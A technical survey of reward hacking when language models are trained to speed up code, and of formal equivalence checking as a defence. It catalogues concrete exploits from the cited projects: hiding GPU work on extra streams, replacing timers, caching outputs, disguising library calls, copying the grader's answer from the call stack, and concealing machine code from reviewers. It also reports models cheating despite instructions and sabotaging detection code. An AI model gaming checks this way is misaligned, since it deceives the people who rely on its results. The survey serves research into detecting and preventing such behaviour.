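# Preventing reward hacking in reinforcement learning for code optimization with formal equivalence checking

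## Training a model to write faster code, and what tests miss

Code optimization means rewriting a program so that it runs faster but computes the same results. Compilers do this with fixed rules. More recently, researchers have trained large language models to do it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, software scores each attempt with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For code optimization, the reward usually comes from running the new program. The program must pass a set of tests, and faster programs get higher rewards.

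Such a score can rise without the code improving. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. In code optimization, it means appearing to speed up code without doing so correctly, for instance by dropping part of the computation or tampering with the timer. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six types of reward hacking from a single training project. Formal equivalence checking may help when the hacked code produces wrong results. It uses software to try to prove that the new program gives the same output as the old one on every allowed input, whereas a test suite compares them on only a small sample.

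### One training step

A step begins with a reference program, the original code, which defines the results that any faster version must produce. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, reads the reference program and writes a new version, the candidate. It does this several times with some randomness, and each attempt is one rollout. Software called the harness then compiles every candidate, runs it on test inputs, compares its outputs with the expected ones and measures its running time. The usual reward multiplies correctness by a function of speed:

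r = c × f(s)

Here c is 1 if the candidate passes every test and 0 otherwise, and s is the speedup, the reference program's running time divided by the candidate's. *SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses f(s) = s.

The scores then have to change the policy. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. Its predecessor needed a second neural network, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares the rollouts for one task with each other. If they earned rewards r₁ to r_G, rollout i gets the advantage

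Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes every token of that rollout more probable and a negative one makes it less probable, within limits on how far one update may move the policy.

Suppose that, in a group of four candidates, three fail a test and the fourth is correct and runs 1.2 times as fast as the reference program. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1.2, so the mean is 0.3 and the correct candidate is 0.9 above it. Now suppose one of the three failing candidates instead skips some work that no test covers, so it passes and runs ten times as fast as the reference. The mean rises to 2.8. The correct candidate is now 1.6 below the mean, and the update makes it *less* likely. A single undetected exploit therefore gets reinforced and also causes training to discourage a real improvement in the same group.

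Designers often flatten f to keep extreme speedups from dominating. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) takes the logarithm of the speedup and gives no extra reward beyond 16 times, while *AMDKernelVault* (2026) caps the speed term at a speedup of 4 times. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced the ratio with steps. Their policy writes GPU kernels, functions that run on a graphics processor in many parallel threads, to replace operations from the neural-network library PyTorch. A wrong kernel scores −1. A correct one scores 1, rising to 2 if it beats PyTorch's ordinary execution by more than 5% and 3 if it also beats PyTorch's compiler by that margin. They used steps because raw speedups contain outliers and favour kernels that are easy to improve.

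Flattening limits how much more reward a fake hundredfold speedup gets than a true fourfold one, but it doesn't stop a fake fourfold speedup from beating a true 1.3-fold one. *MusaCoder* (2026) goes further and treats anomalous speedups as failures, but a cheat with a believable speedup would still pass. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) points out that a model can also collect reward easily with correct code by copying the reference implementation, which passes every correctness check and has a speedup of about 1.

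How the reward combines correctness with speed matters a good deal. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared several forms in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*. Their policy solves competitive-programming problems from scratch, and its speed is measured against human submissions. The training loop is otherwise the one described above, with 16 rollouts per problem. When they rewarded speed alone, the share of correct solutions fell to zero, which is unsurprising because a program that prints something without computing it is hard to beat on time. When they added a speed score to a correctness score, fast but wrong code could still earn some reward, and a 7-billion-parameter model ended up solving 35.8% of problems correctly. It reached 46.2% when the reward required a solution to be both correct and fast.

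### Noise in the timer

Timings are unreliable even when no candidate cheats. Chambon and colleagues measured an average running time of 88 milliseconds on the tests that came with their problems. Scheduling and other overheads can disturb a measurement by 10 to 100 milliseconds, so the noise can be as large as the running time itself. When they ran the tests on the same machines that were training the model, rerunning unchanged code moved its rank among a fixed set of human solutions by 41.2 percentage points on average.

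GRPO can amplify such accidents. If one of 16 equally good rollouts gets a lucky measurement and scores 1.05 while the others score 1, dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives it an advantage of almost 4, the same as it would have received for a tenfold speedup. Chambon and colleagues therefore subtracted the mean but didn't divide by the standard deviation. They also generated larger tests, moved timing to an isolated cluster, enlarged the training batches, and discarded rollouts more than 30 updates old, because the state of the timing machines drifts. A yes-or-no reward for ranking among the faster human solutions worked better than a finely graded one, probably because coarse grades filter out some of the noise.

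With all this in place, 31.3% of the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions were correct and in the faster half of human submissions, compared with 18.0% after training for correctness alone. With a simple running-time reward on the original tests, the share was at most 18.9%. So a model can learn from measured running time, but this takes some engineering. A proof of equivalence would not have helped with that engineering, because it covers only what a program computes, not how long it takes to run.

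### What passing the tests leaves open

The factor c in the reward is meant to indicate correctness, but it only records whether a candidate passed the tests. A candidate that is wrong on one input in 10,000 passes 100 independent random tests with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. Catching it with 95% probability would take roughly 30,000 tests. Dai and colleagues check each kernel on five random inputs, following the protocol of the benchmark KernelBench. Five inputs would miss this candidate 99.95% of the time.

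The calculation assumes that errors occur at random with respect to the tests. A candidate specialised to the tested inputs, in the extreme case a table of stored answers, passes no matter how many tests there are. Hiding the tests from the policy rules out such a table, but the code can still rely on a pattern in the hidden inputs, such as lists that are never empty or matrices that always have the same size.

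Gaps like these matter much more under optimization pressure than in ordinary software development. Code that handles a rare case, such as a bounds check, a branch for negative numbers, or a final loop over leftover elements, takes time to run. Deleting it makes the program faster, and if no test reaches the case, the harness scores the deletion as a real improvement. Deleting code is also easier than finding a real improvement, which may take a new algorithm. Training gives the model many chances to stumble on such an exploit. Chambon and colleagues process about three problems with 16 rollouts each per update, for 10,000 updates, or some 480,000 candidates. If only one candidate in 10,000 contained an exploit by chance, training would still have around 48 opportunities to reinforce it.

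Real test suites have gaps of this size. Chambon and colleagues examined 257 problems from their source collection, using human submissions already known to be wrong. On 81 of the problems, more than 5% of the wrong submissions passed the original tests. In a smaller sample, 61% of the 41 wrong submissions for one problem passed. People wrote these programs to solve the problems, and no training process steered them toward gaps in the tests, so the figures probably understate how often a trained policy's wrong programs could pass. Additional tests help. On one problem, they cut the share of wrong submissions that passed from 33% to zero, and exposed three bugs in solutions that had counted as correct.

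Tests with high coverage, meaning that they execute most lines of the code, can still miss errors, because a line can work for one value and fail for another. *SysLLMatic* (2025), a system that uses language models to speed up whole applications, relied on existing test suites with relatively high coverage of the rewritten parts, but a manual review found two incorrect optimizations that had passed the tests. In one application, the Java code analyser PMD, the optimized version gave a different result from the original for 2 of 601 files. A random sample of 100 of those files would have had a 69% chance of missing both. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) argues more generally that tests specify correct behaviour only partially, so an agent can satisfy them without solving the problem.

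### Equivalence, refinement and a checker's verdicts

Two programs are equivalent if they give the same results on every allowed input. With 32-bit integers that wrap around on overflow, as in Java, x + x is equivalent to 2 * x, but 2 * x / 2 is not equivalent to x. The last two agree for every x between about minus one billion and one billion, but at x = 1,073,741,824 the doubling overflows and 2 * x / 2 gives −1,073,741,824. An input like this, on which two programs differ, is called a counterexample. Replacing 2 * x / 2 with x saves time and passes any test suite made of small numbers.

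In C the same replacement is legal, because signed integer overflow is undefined behaviour, which means the language allows any result. Compilers therefore have to preserve only a one-directional relation, called refinement. A candidate refines the reference program if, on every input, it shows only behaviour that the reference program allows. Lopes and Regehr, in *Alive2 Part 1*, give a small example from LLVM, a widely used compiler framework in which division by zero is undefined. One function returns x / y. Another returns 8888 when y is 0, and x / y otherwise. The second refines the first, because it only picks a result for a case the first leaves undefined. The first does not refine the second, and y = 0 is the counterexample, since a program that relied on getting 8888 could then get any result. When neither program has undefined behaviour, refinement amounts to equivalence, as Lopes,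 Lee and colleagues (2021) note in *Alive2*.

A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong candidate, and complete if it never fails to accept a right one. Accepting only exact copies of a deterministic reference program would be perfectly sound and useless, since it would reject every speedup. A test suite with correct expected outputs errs in the opposite direction. It accepts every right candidate, which makes it complete, and some wrong ones, which makes it unsound. (The Alive2 paper uses "soundness" for something else, the absence of false alarms.)

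Many checkers use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas over values such as integers, bit patterns and arrays can be satisfied. The formula states that some input makes the two programs differ. If the solver finds such an input, that input is a counterexample, and if it shows that none exists, it has proved the programs equivalent. The result is inconclusive if the solver runs out of time or the code contains a feature the checker does not support. According to Lopes and Regehr, floating-point operations and wide integer divisions are common causes of timeouts.

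### Why no checker does everything

No checker for general programs can be sound, complete and certain to finish. This follows from Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, a non-trivial property of the function it computes. Computing the same function as a given reference program is such a property. The result can also be proved directly. For any program Q, let A be a function that returns 0 for every natural number n, and let B be a function that runs Q for n steps and returns 1 if Q has stopped by then, and 0 otherwise. A and B are equivalent exactly when Q never stops. A perfect equivalence checker could therefore decide whether any program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Since A and B always finish, equivalence is undecidable even for programs that always terminate.

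Real computers have finite memory, so the question is decidable in principle. But checking every input is impractical, because a function of just two 64-bit integers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs.

Practical equivalence checkers trade away either generality, conclusive answers, or soundness. Some accept only certain programs, such as code without loops. Others stay sound but can return inconclusive verdicts, so training needs a rule for rewarding candidates whose correctness is unknown. Bounded checkers are sound only up to a limit. Alive2, the LLVM tool that Lopes and Regehr built, unrolled loops once in the version they describe, so it could not detect errors that appear only when a loop runs for more than one iteration. This is still a much stronger check than a hundred tests, because it covers all inputs within the bound. But a policy trained against such a checker could learn to write code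 whose errors first appear in the second iteration.

### Three routes to a proof

Translation validation checks each output of an optimizer against its input and proves refinement for that pair only. It doesn't require anyone to understand or trust the optimizer, so it works well when the optimizer is a neural network.

A dedicated equivalence checker targets one kind of program, such as GPU kernels, and uses the regular structure of those programs to prove things that a general tool cannot. It returns an inconclusive verdict for code outside that class.

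In a verified compiler, the transformations are proved once, with a machine-checked proof, to always preserve the meaning of the input program. If the policy may only choose among proved transformations, it cannot produce a wrong program, but it also cannot find speedups that require other transformations.

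## Documented cases of gamed speedups

How much a proof of equivalence would help depends on how models fake speedups. The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Tokyo research company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. The system used language models in an evolutionary search for faster GPU kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its graphics processors. Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over ordinary PyTorch operations. Within days, outside users reran the published kernels and found that one with a claimed speedup of about 150 times ran three times slower than PyTorch. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code.

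KernelBench, a benchmark that many projects use for training, had a flaw that made it possible for a candidate program to pass the output comparison after computing only part of the output, or none of it. Memory on a graphics processor keeps its old contents until a program overwrites them. If the harness runs the reference program first and then releases its memory, the candidate may receive the same block for its own output, with the right answer already in it. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) removed the flaw by running the candidate before the reference program.

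### Exploits that appeared in training

Sakana's language models had fixed weights, so an exploit could spread through the search but, unlike in reinforcement learning, could not change the models.

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 250 KernelBench tasks with measured speedup as the reward. In their first version, the overall speedup was 18 times, but they then found that 82 of the 250 generated implementations (32.8%) ran work that the timer did not track. A graphics processor takes its work from queues called streams, and KernelBench timed only the main stream, with one mark before the candidate's work and another after it. The 82 implementations created extra streams and ran operations there, so the main stream could reach the second mark while the others were still busy. The computation itself was no faster. After Li and colleagues closed this and other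 loopholes, the average speedup was 3.12 times and the median 1.42 times.

The same policy found several other exploits. Some candidates returned an object that looked like a result but only stored the inputs. The object did the calculation when the harness compared it with the expected output, after timing had stopped. GitHub users discovered this exploit. Other candidates reduced a setting such as the batch size so that there was less to compute.

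Li and colleagues also found candidates that stored each result under the memory address of its input and returned the stored result whenever another input arrived at the same address. If the new input contains different numbers, the old result is wrong. But the correctness check has to tolerate small numerical differences, and in a few cases the old result was close enough to pass. Li and colleagues write that such exploits become apparent only during training and often take careful human inspection to detect.

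In a simpler exploit reported by Baronio and colleagues, an early 7-billion-parameter model that was supposed to write CUDA code often reused the PyTorch reference program instead. Some candidates copied the program outright, and some inherited its code by subclassing it. Others wrapped a faulty CUDA kernel in an error handler that called PyTorch when the kernel failed.

GRPO amplifies copying the reference much as it amplifies a lucky timing. The reward was 0.3 for correctness plus the speedup, so a copy, with a speedup of about 1, scores about 1.3. If every other rollout in its group fails and scores 0, the copy gets the same advantage as a much faster kernel would. Training therefore reinforces copying most on tasks the policy cannot yet solve.

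Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model for this reason, but it still took shortcuts. On tasks that called for merging several operations into one kernel, it rewrote operations that needed little compute and left the compute-heavy one, such as a convolution, in PyTorch.

*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* describes six similar types of hack. The policy had to write kernels in Triton, a language for GPU programming. Some candidates simply called PyTorch's own operator. Others did so and then passed the result through a kernel that copied it unchanged, or used kernels to add zeros and multiply by ones. Some ran a real kernel but discarded its output. Others put the custom kernel behind a condition that always chose the PyTorch branch, or defined a kernel but never called it. The paper doesn't report how often each type occurred.

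In all six, PyTorch performs the main computation, so the output can be correct. Under the paper's reward formula, a correct candidate that matches the speed of PyTorch's compiler earns 0.55 out of 1, while one that runs twice as fast earns 0.77. A disguised PyTorch call that matches the compiler's speed would therefore earn about 70% of the reward for a real doubling of speed.

### Exploits found in search and evaluation

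Agents with fixed weights find similar exploits when they can revise and rerun their code many times. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li et al., 2026), a team of agents wrote three kernels used in large language models. In early runs on one kernel, the reported speedup sometimes exceeded 1,000 times. The harness reused the same input tensors in every timed iteration, and an agent had added a cache that recognised them, so after the first iteration the kernel just returned the stored output. The researchers noticed because the speedups were implausibly large, and they banned such caches. The final version of this kernel was 93 times as fast as the PyTorch reference.

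Another kernel in the same project achieved a 1,101-fold speedup, which Luo and colleagues count as real. The kernel picks the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens from a sequence. When the sequence has 2,048 tokens or fewer, the kernel can pick them all without scoring them, whereas the PyTorch reference scores them anyway. The size of a speedup is therefore a poor guide to whether it is genuine. A formal equivalence check is better suited to this question, because it could accept the shortcut for short sequences and reject a kernel that also skipped the scoring for long ones.

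METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, published transcripts of OpenAI's o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). Asked to speed up a GPU kernel, o3 submitted a program that searched the Python call stack for the answer the grader had already computed and returned it. The program also stopped the timer from waiting for the GPU to finish. METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that the difference may arise because the model could read the scoring code in RE-Bench.

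The problem also occurs outside GPU programming. The GSO benchmark (2025) tests whether agents can speed up established software libraries, such as NumPy and pandas, and compares their results with expert developers' optimizations. Its maintainers later added a hack detector and found that up to 30% of a model's attempts were hacks that the correctness tests had missed.

The most detailed counts come from NVIDIA. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, ran agents on 235 kernel problems to produce strong baselines for a new benchmark. Runtime checks and a language model that reviewed the code rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total:

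| Exploit | Submissions | Share of rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Computing with fewer bits than the task required, then converting back | 259 | 44.0% |
| Replacing timing functions so that they reported shorter times | 134 | 22.8% |
| Hiding work on extra streams | 100 | 17.0% |
| Storing the output during the correctness check and returning it during timing | 67 | 11.4% |
| Other | 29 | 4.9% |

The last row covers the cases left over after the four counted types. These include work in background threads, misuse of a PyTorch function for parallel execution, and candidates that stopped computing after their first successful check.

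Lin and colleagues describe a candidate that recorded a sequence of GPU operations to replay later. The recording pass did the calculation and filled the output memory with the right answer. But the main kernel ran on a different stream from the one being recorded, so the recording was empty, and every timed replay did nothing and finished almost instantly. Such a fault could easily arise by accident, and a speed reward would reinforce it anyway. In other submissions, agents embedded machine code as encoded text and loaded it while the program ran, which hid it from anyone reviewing the source.

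### What each exploit falsifies

An equivalence proof covers only what a candidate computes, so it cannot be used to detect a false runtime measurement or a rule violation that leaves the output unchanged. The cases can be sorted by whether such a proof would catch them.

| What the exploit falsifies | Seen in training | Seen in search or evaluation | Would a proof about the function reject it? |
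|---|---|---|---|
| The function computed | Smaller task sizes (Li and colleagues) | Lowered precision (Lin and colleagues) | Yes, but for precision only if the proof models rounding |
| State carried between calls | Results stored by address (Li and colleagues) | Leftover answers in memory (Sakana); stored outputs (Lin and colleagues, Luo and colleagues) | Leftover answers, yes; stored results, only if the proof covers the stored data |
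| The clock | Extra streams, delayed calculation (Li and colleagues) | Extra streams, altered timing functions (Lin and colleagues) | No |
| The checker | None in these projects | The grader's answer copied (o3); machine code hidden from review (Lin and colleagues) | Yes, if the checker refuses code it cannot analyse |
| The task's rules | Copying the reference (Baronio and colleagues); the six types in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5* | None in these projects | No, because the output is right |

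Sakana's case is an example of carried-over state, since an earlier run of the reference program had left the correct answer in the output memory. Formal equivalence checking would still have caught it, because equivalence must hold for any initial contents of that memory. A kernel that leaves part of the memory unwritten gives the wrong result for almost any contents other than the leftover answer.

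Stored outputs are harder to catch, because a candidate with a cache computes the right answer on its first call, and a proof that covers only a single call from a fresh start will accept it. A checker that also models the stored data can find a counterexample in which two calls have different numbers at the same address. It would then have to analyse the Python code around the kernel as well, because the cache is there in the example Li and colleagues print.

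By NVIDIA's counts, 259 of the 589 rejected submissions lowered numerical precision. Only these cases concern the function itself, so a proof about the function alone could have stopped at most 44% of the total. That figure assumes the proof models the machine's rounding. A checker that treats numbers as exact could not distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic and would have stopped none of them. A proof that also covered stored data could have stopped the 67 submissions that cached outputs, which raises the upper limit to 326, or 55%. Another 234, about 40%, altered the timer or hid work from it, and no proof about results would have stopped them. If all 29 remaining submissions stopped computing after the first check, the upper limit would rise to 60%.

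Equivalence checking looks less effective against exploits that arose in training. It would not have caught any of the 82 stream exploits in *CUDA-L1*, or copies of the reference program, which are trivially equivalent to it.

Such counts are biased because they include only exploits that somebody caught, and a fake 1,000-fold speedup attracts more attention than a kernel that gives a wrong result on one rare input. A list of rejected hacks would not have included the wrong programs that passed the original tests in Chambon and colleagues' sample. NVIDIA's harness compares outputs on a limited number of random inputs, so some of the submissions it accepted may also be wrong in ways that only a proof would reveal. The 44% limit therefore applies only to the exploits NVIDIA found, and the share of wrong functions among all exploits could be higher.

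### More steps, more hacking

Longer optimization seems to make the problem worse. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports on thousands of runs with three frontier models and five agent set-ups. The agents could see one set of evaluations but not a second, more realistic set. A run counted as reward hacking if its score improved on the visible set but not on the hidden one. By this measure, 73.8% of optimizations were hacks on KernelBench and 46.8% were on ALE-Bench, which covers algorithmic problems. The share of hacks rose from 26.4% at 10 optimization steps to 57.8% at 100.

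This definition is broader than the one behind NVIDIA's 14.5%, which probably explains much of the gap between the two figures. A kernel tuned too closely to the visible input sizes could count as a hack even if it is correct and involves no trick, and an equivalence proof would not catch it. The researchers also had agents stop and criticise their own work, at random or after a sudden jump in the score. This cut hacking on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. On ALE-Bench it had no consistent benefit, and hacking increased in some settings.

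Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found a similar pattern in ordinary software development, where speed was not the goal. Their agents built 30 systems, from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests combined the same features. Every frontier agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests. The researchers measured hacking as the gap between visible and hidden scores. This gap grew with program size, by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code at the 90th percentile, though size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

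In *SpecBench*, extra search steps did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none reached zero. One agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs. Equivalence checkers are designed to catch this kind of program, but they need a reference program to compare it with, and *SpecBench* agents start from a written specification. Code optimization is better suited to formal checking because the slower original program is always available as a reference.

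### Instructions and newer models

In 2025, METR told o3 not to cheat and found that this barely helped. More recent results are somewhat better. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and the instructions increased cheating in four models. Some cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test infrastructure. MIRI's September 2026 survey, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that agents sometimes ignore such instructions even while mentioning them in their written reasoning.

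A fall to 8.5% is not very reassuring for a training run. If each task had 16 rollouts, and each rollout independently had an 8.5% chance of containing an attempt to cheat, about three in four tasks would have at least one such rollout.

The newest models may cheat less by default. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), published on the technology site TechRadar on 6 December, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Its source appears to be the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on 1 December. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

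These figures concern agents in general and come from 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Gray Swan counts that as reward hacking, but it has little in common with a kernel that hides work on a second stream.

Earlier tests in 2026 had less favourable results for the same two companies. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) observed attempts to cheat from every model it tested for cheating, and the models did not reliably admit to it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks, which ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 over 475 runs each. GPT-5.6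 Sol cheated slightly more often (12.6%) than the older GPT-5.5 (11.4%). The tasks differ too much from Gray Swan's to show how far cheating has fallen since.

These rates describe finished models, which no longer learn from the test. A policy in training gets a higher reward each time an exploit works, so a rate that starts low can rise. The 32.8% in *CUDA-L1* is the only frequency among these cases from training on code speed, and it covers one type of exploit in a 2025 project.

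### Effects beyond the task

A faked speedup wastes computing time and may put a faulty kernel into use. The training that produced it can also change how the model behaves elsewhere. In Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments where those methods worked. One method was to exit the test program early with a success code.

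As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to the tasks it cheated on. It cooperated with fictional malicious users and reasoned about hiding its goals. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. The set-up made cheating unusually easy to learn, so the 12% figure does not predict the rate in a typical training run on kernels.

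The effect depended partly on how the training prompt presented the exploit. When the prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable in these environments, the model kept cheating, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%.

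## Translation validation: proving a single rewrite correct

Proving that a compiler always preserves the meaning of programs is hard, and the proof has to be redone whenever the compiler changes. *Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) proposed instead checking after each run that the output preserves the meaning of the input. Each proof covers only that input and output, so developers can keep changing the compiler. For the same reason, the method can be used on a policy whose weights change at every training step.

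Their design pairs an analyzer with a much simpler proof checker. The analyzer searches for a proof and produces either a proof script or a counterexample. The checker then verifies the script. The analyzer can be complicated and even faulty, because the checker rejects any script with a mistake.

*Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) applied the idea to the C compiler GCC, comparing the program before and after each optimization pass. The validator took about as much effort to build as one such pass. It could handle most of the optimizations GCC makes within a single function, even when GCC was compiling itself or the Linux kernel, but it made compilation four times slower. For some optimizations, it also raised false alarms in about 10% of functions because it couldn't prove the change correct. In training, a false alarm would penalise a correct candidate.

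### From two functions to one formula

Alive2 automates the proof with an SMT solver. It works on LLVM's intermediate representation (IR), the form a program takes inside the compiler between source code and machine code. Comparing two C functions therefore requires compiling both to IR first.

Take the earlier rewrite, in which the reference program returns x * 2 / 2 and the candidate returns x, this time with 8-bit signed integers, which run from −128 to 127 and wrap around on overflow. Alive2 leaves x as an unknown and builds an expression for what each function returns. If a function has branches, it merges their results into one conditional expression. It then asks the solver whether any input makes the two results differ:

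∃x: (x × 2) / 2 ≠ x

This formula uses 8-bit machine arithmetic, so the solver can return x = 64 as a counterexample. Doubling 64 gives 128, which is one more than the largest signed 8-bit value and wraps to −128. Halving that gives −64, but the candidate returns 64, so the rewrite is wrong. It fails for every x above 63 or below −64, which is half of all inputs.

With 8 bits, one could try all 256 values. For larger types, the solver usually turns the formula into a circuit of Boolean operations (bit-blasting) and uses logical deduction to rule out large groups of inputs at once.

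### Undefined behaviour and poison

Now suppose overflow is undefined, as it is for C's int type. LLVM expresses this with a flag on the multiplication. If a flagged multiplication overflows, its result is *poison*, a special value that means the program has no defined result at this point. Arithmetic on poison mostly gives more poison. Some uses of poison, such as branching on it, trigger *immediate* undefined behaviour, after which the program may do anything. Division by zero also triggers immediate undefined behaviour, even when no poison is involved.

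LLVM has the milder form to give the optimizer more freedom. A compiler can move a multiplication out of a loop without first proving that it never overflows, since an unused poison value has no effect.

Alive2 keeps a second expression for each value, which records when the value is poison. The reference function returns poison when x is above 63 or below −64, and the candidate may return anything there. The solver therefore only has to look at the remaining inputs:

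∃x: −64 ≤ x ≤ 63 and (x × 2) / 2 ≠ x

No such x exists, because doubling doesn't overflow in this range. So the same rewrite is now correct.

The opposite rewrite, from x to x * 2 / 2, is still wrong. At x = 64 the reference returns 64 and the candidate returns poison. As in the earlier division example, refinement holds in only one direction. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define it with three conditions that must hold for every input:

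- If the reference triggers immediate undefined behaviour, the candidate may do anything.
- If the reference returns poison, the candidate may return any value or poison, but must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour.
- If the reference returns an ordinary value, the candidate must return the same value and must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour.

A candidate can therefore do whatever it likes on inputs for which the reference is undefined, which a policy could exploit.

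Checking for poison also exposes errors that tests can hardly detect. Lopes and colleagues found one in LLVM's own vectorizer, the part of the compiler that replaces operations on single numbers with operations on several numbers at once. The original code computed ((a + b) + c) + d, and the vectorized code computed (a + c) + (b + d). With the 8-bit values 100, −100, 100 and −100, the original never goes above 100, but the new version computes 100 + 100, which overflows and gives poison. An ordinary processor wraps around on overflow, so both versions return 0 and running them would show no difference. But a later optimization may rely on the flag that marks the additions as never overflowing, which could make the program go wrong. The fix was to drop the flag from the new additions.

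Alive2 splits the refinement check into a sequence of smaller queries, including ones about undefined behaviour, returned values and the contents of memory. The first query checks that the assumptions about the inputs don't contradict each other. If they did, no input would satisfy them, and the solver could "prove" any rewrite correct.

### How far the solver gets

Alive2 is a much stricter check than LLVM's own test suite. When Lopes and colleagues ran it on about 36,000 functions from that suite, which LLVM normally passes, it reported 121 violations of refinement. Fifteen of these came from faults in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail. The researchers reported 47 new bugs to LLVM's developers, who had fixed 28 by publication, some with the researchers' patches.

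Results on whole applications were more modest. While compiling the database SQLite, LLVM produced about 12,200 pairs of functions that differed before and after optimization:

| Verdict | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 2,314 | 19% |
| Refuted | 38 | 0.3% |
| Out of time or memory | 2,202 | 18% |
| Unsupported feature | 7,543 | 62% |

The unsupported features included function pointers and some library functions. These figures are from 2021. Developers can add support for missing features, but timeouts are harder to fix. Raising the solver's time limit from one minute to five on SQLite and four other programs increased the number of proofs by less than 5%.

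Multiplication and division are especially hard because the Boolean circuit obscures their algebraic structure. For example, (x / y) * y is never greater than x for unsigned integers, because division rounds down. But when Liao and colleagues gave Alive2 two hours to prove this for 32-bit numbers, it didn't finish.

Alive2 also misses some errors. In a test by Lopes and colleagues, it found 29 of 36 known LLVM bugs picked at random. It missed five because it assumed that a called function never changes the caller's local variables, even if it has a pointer to them. Of the other two, one involved an infinite loop and one a loop that runs about 65,000 times. Alive2 also depends on the SMT solver Z3 being correct. Alive2's developers found six bugs that could make Z3 give wrong answers, and Alive2 has no separate proof checker like the one Pnueli and colleagues proposed.

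### Loops, up to a bound

Because a formula has a fixed length, Alive2 unrolls each loop by copying its body a fixed number of times and excludes inputs that would need more iterations.

A higher bound covers more inputs but makes the formula larger. On LLVM's test suite, the number of proofs fell as the bound rose, because more checks ran out of time or memory. Vectorized code needs particularly high bounds. If one iteration of the candidate does the work of 32 iterations of the reference, covering two iterations of the candidate takes 64 copies of the reference's loop body.

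*LLM-Vectorizer* (Taneja, Laird and colleagues, 2024) used Alive2 to check GPT-4's attempts to vectorize 149 C loops with instructions that process eight 32-bit integers at once. With up to 100 attempts per loop, GPT-4 produced a version of 125 loops that gave the same results as the original on random inputs. Alive2 could decide only 43 of these 125 without help. The researchers then simplified its task, for instance by unrolling the reference loop in C beforehand and by checking array elements separately where they don't depend on each other. With these changes, Alive2 proved 57 of the 125 correct and refuted 37, while 31 remained inconclusive.

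Translation validation proved a vectorized version correct for 38% of the 149 loops. It also refuted GPT-4's code for 37 loops, or 30% of those where the code had passed the tests. These refutations matter more for training, because a reward based on those tests would have counted all 37 incorrect versions as correct.

Some of the 37 might not give wrong results in practice. In one example, the original loop reads the array c only when an element of b is zero or negative. The vectorized version always loads eight elements of c and discards the ones it doesn't need. The extra loads can trigger undefined behaviour that the original avoids, but on many runs nothing goes wrong.

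The 57 proofs are limited too, because they assume that the arrays don't overlap in memory. Without this assumption, Alive2 refutes even a correct-looking vectorization of a[i] = b[i] + 1. If b starts one element before a, each step of the original loop reads the value written by the previous step, whereas the vectorized loop reads eight old values at once.

They also assume that the number of iterations is a multiple of the number of elements processed at once, usually eight. Vectorized code normally needs a final loop for leftover elements, and a speed reward encourages deleting it. Suppose a candidate without this loop receives an array of ten elements. It processes 16 and writes six results past the end of the array. The check can't detect this because the assumption rules out arrays of that length.

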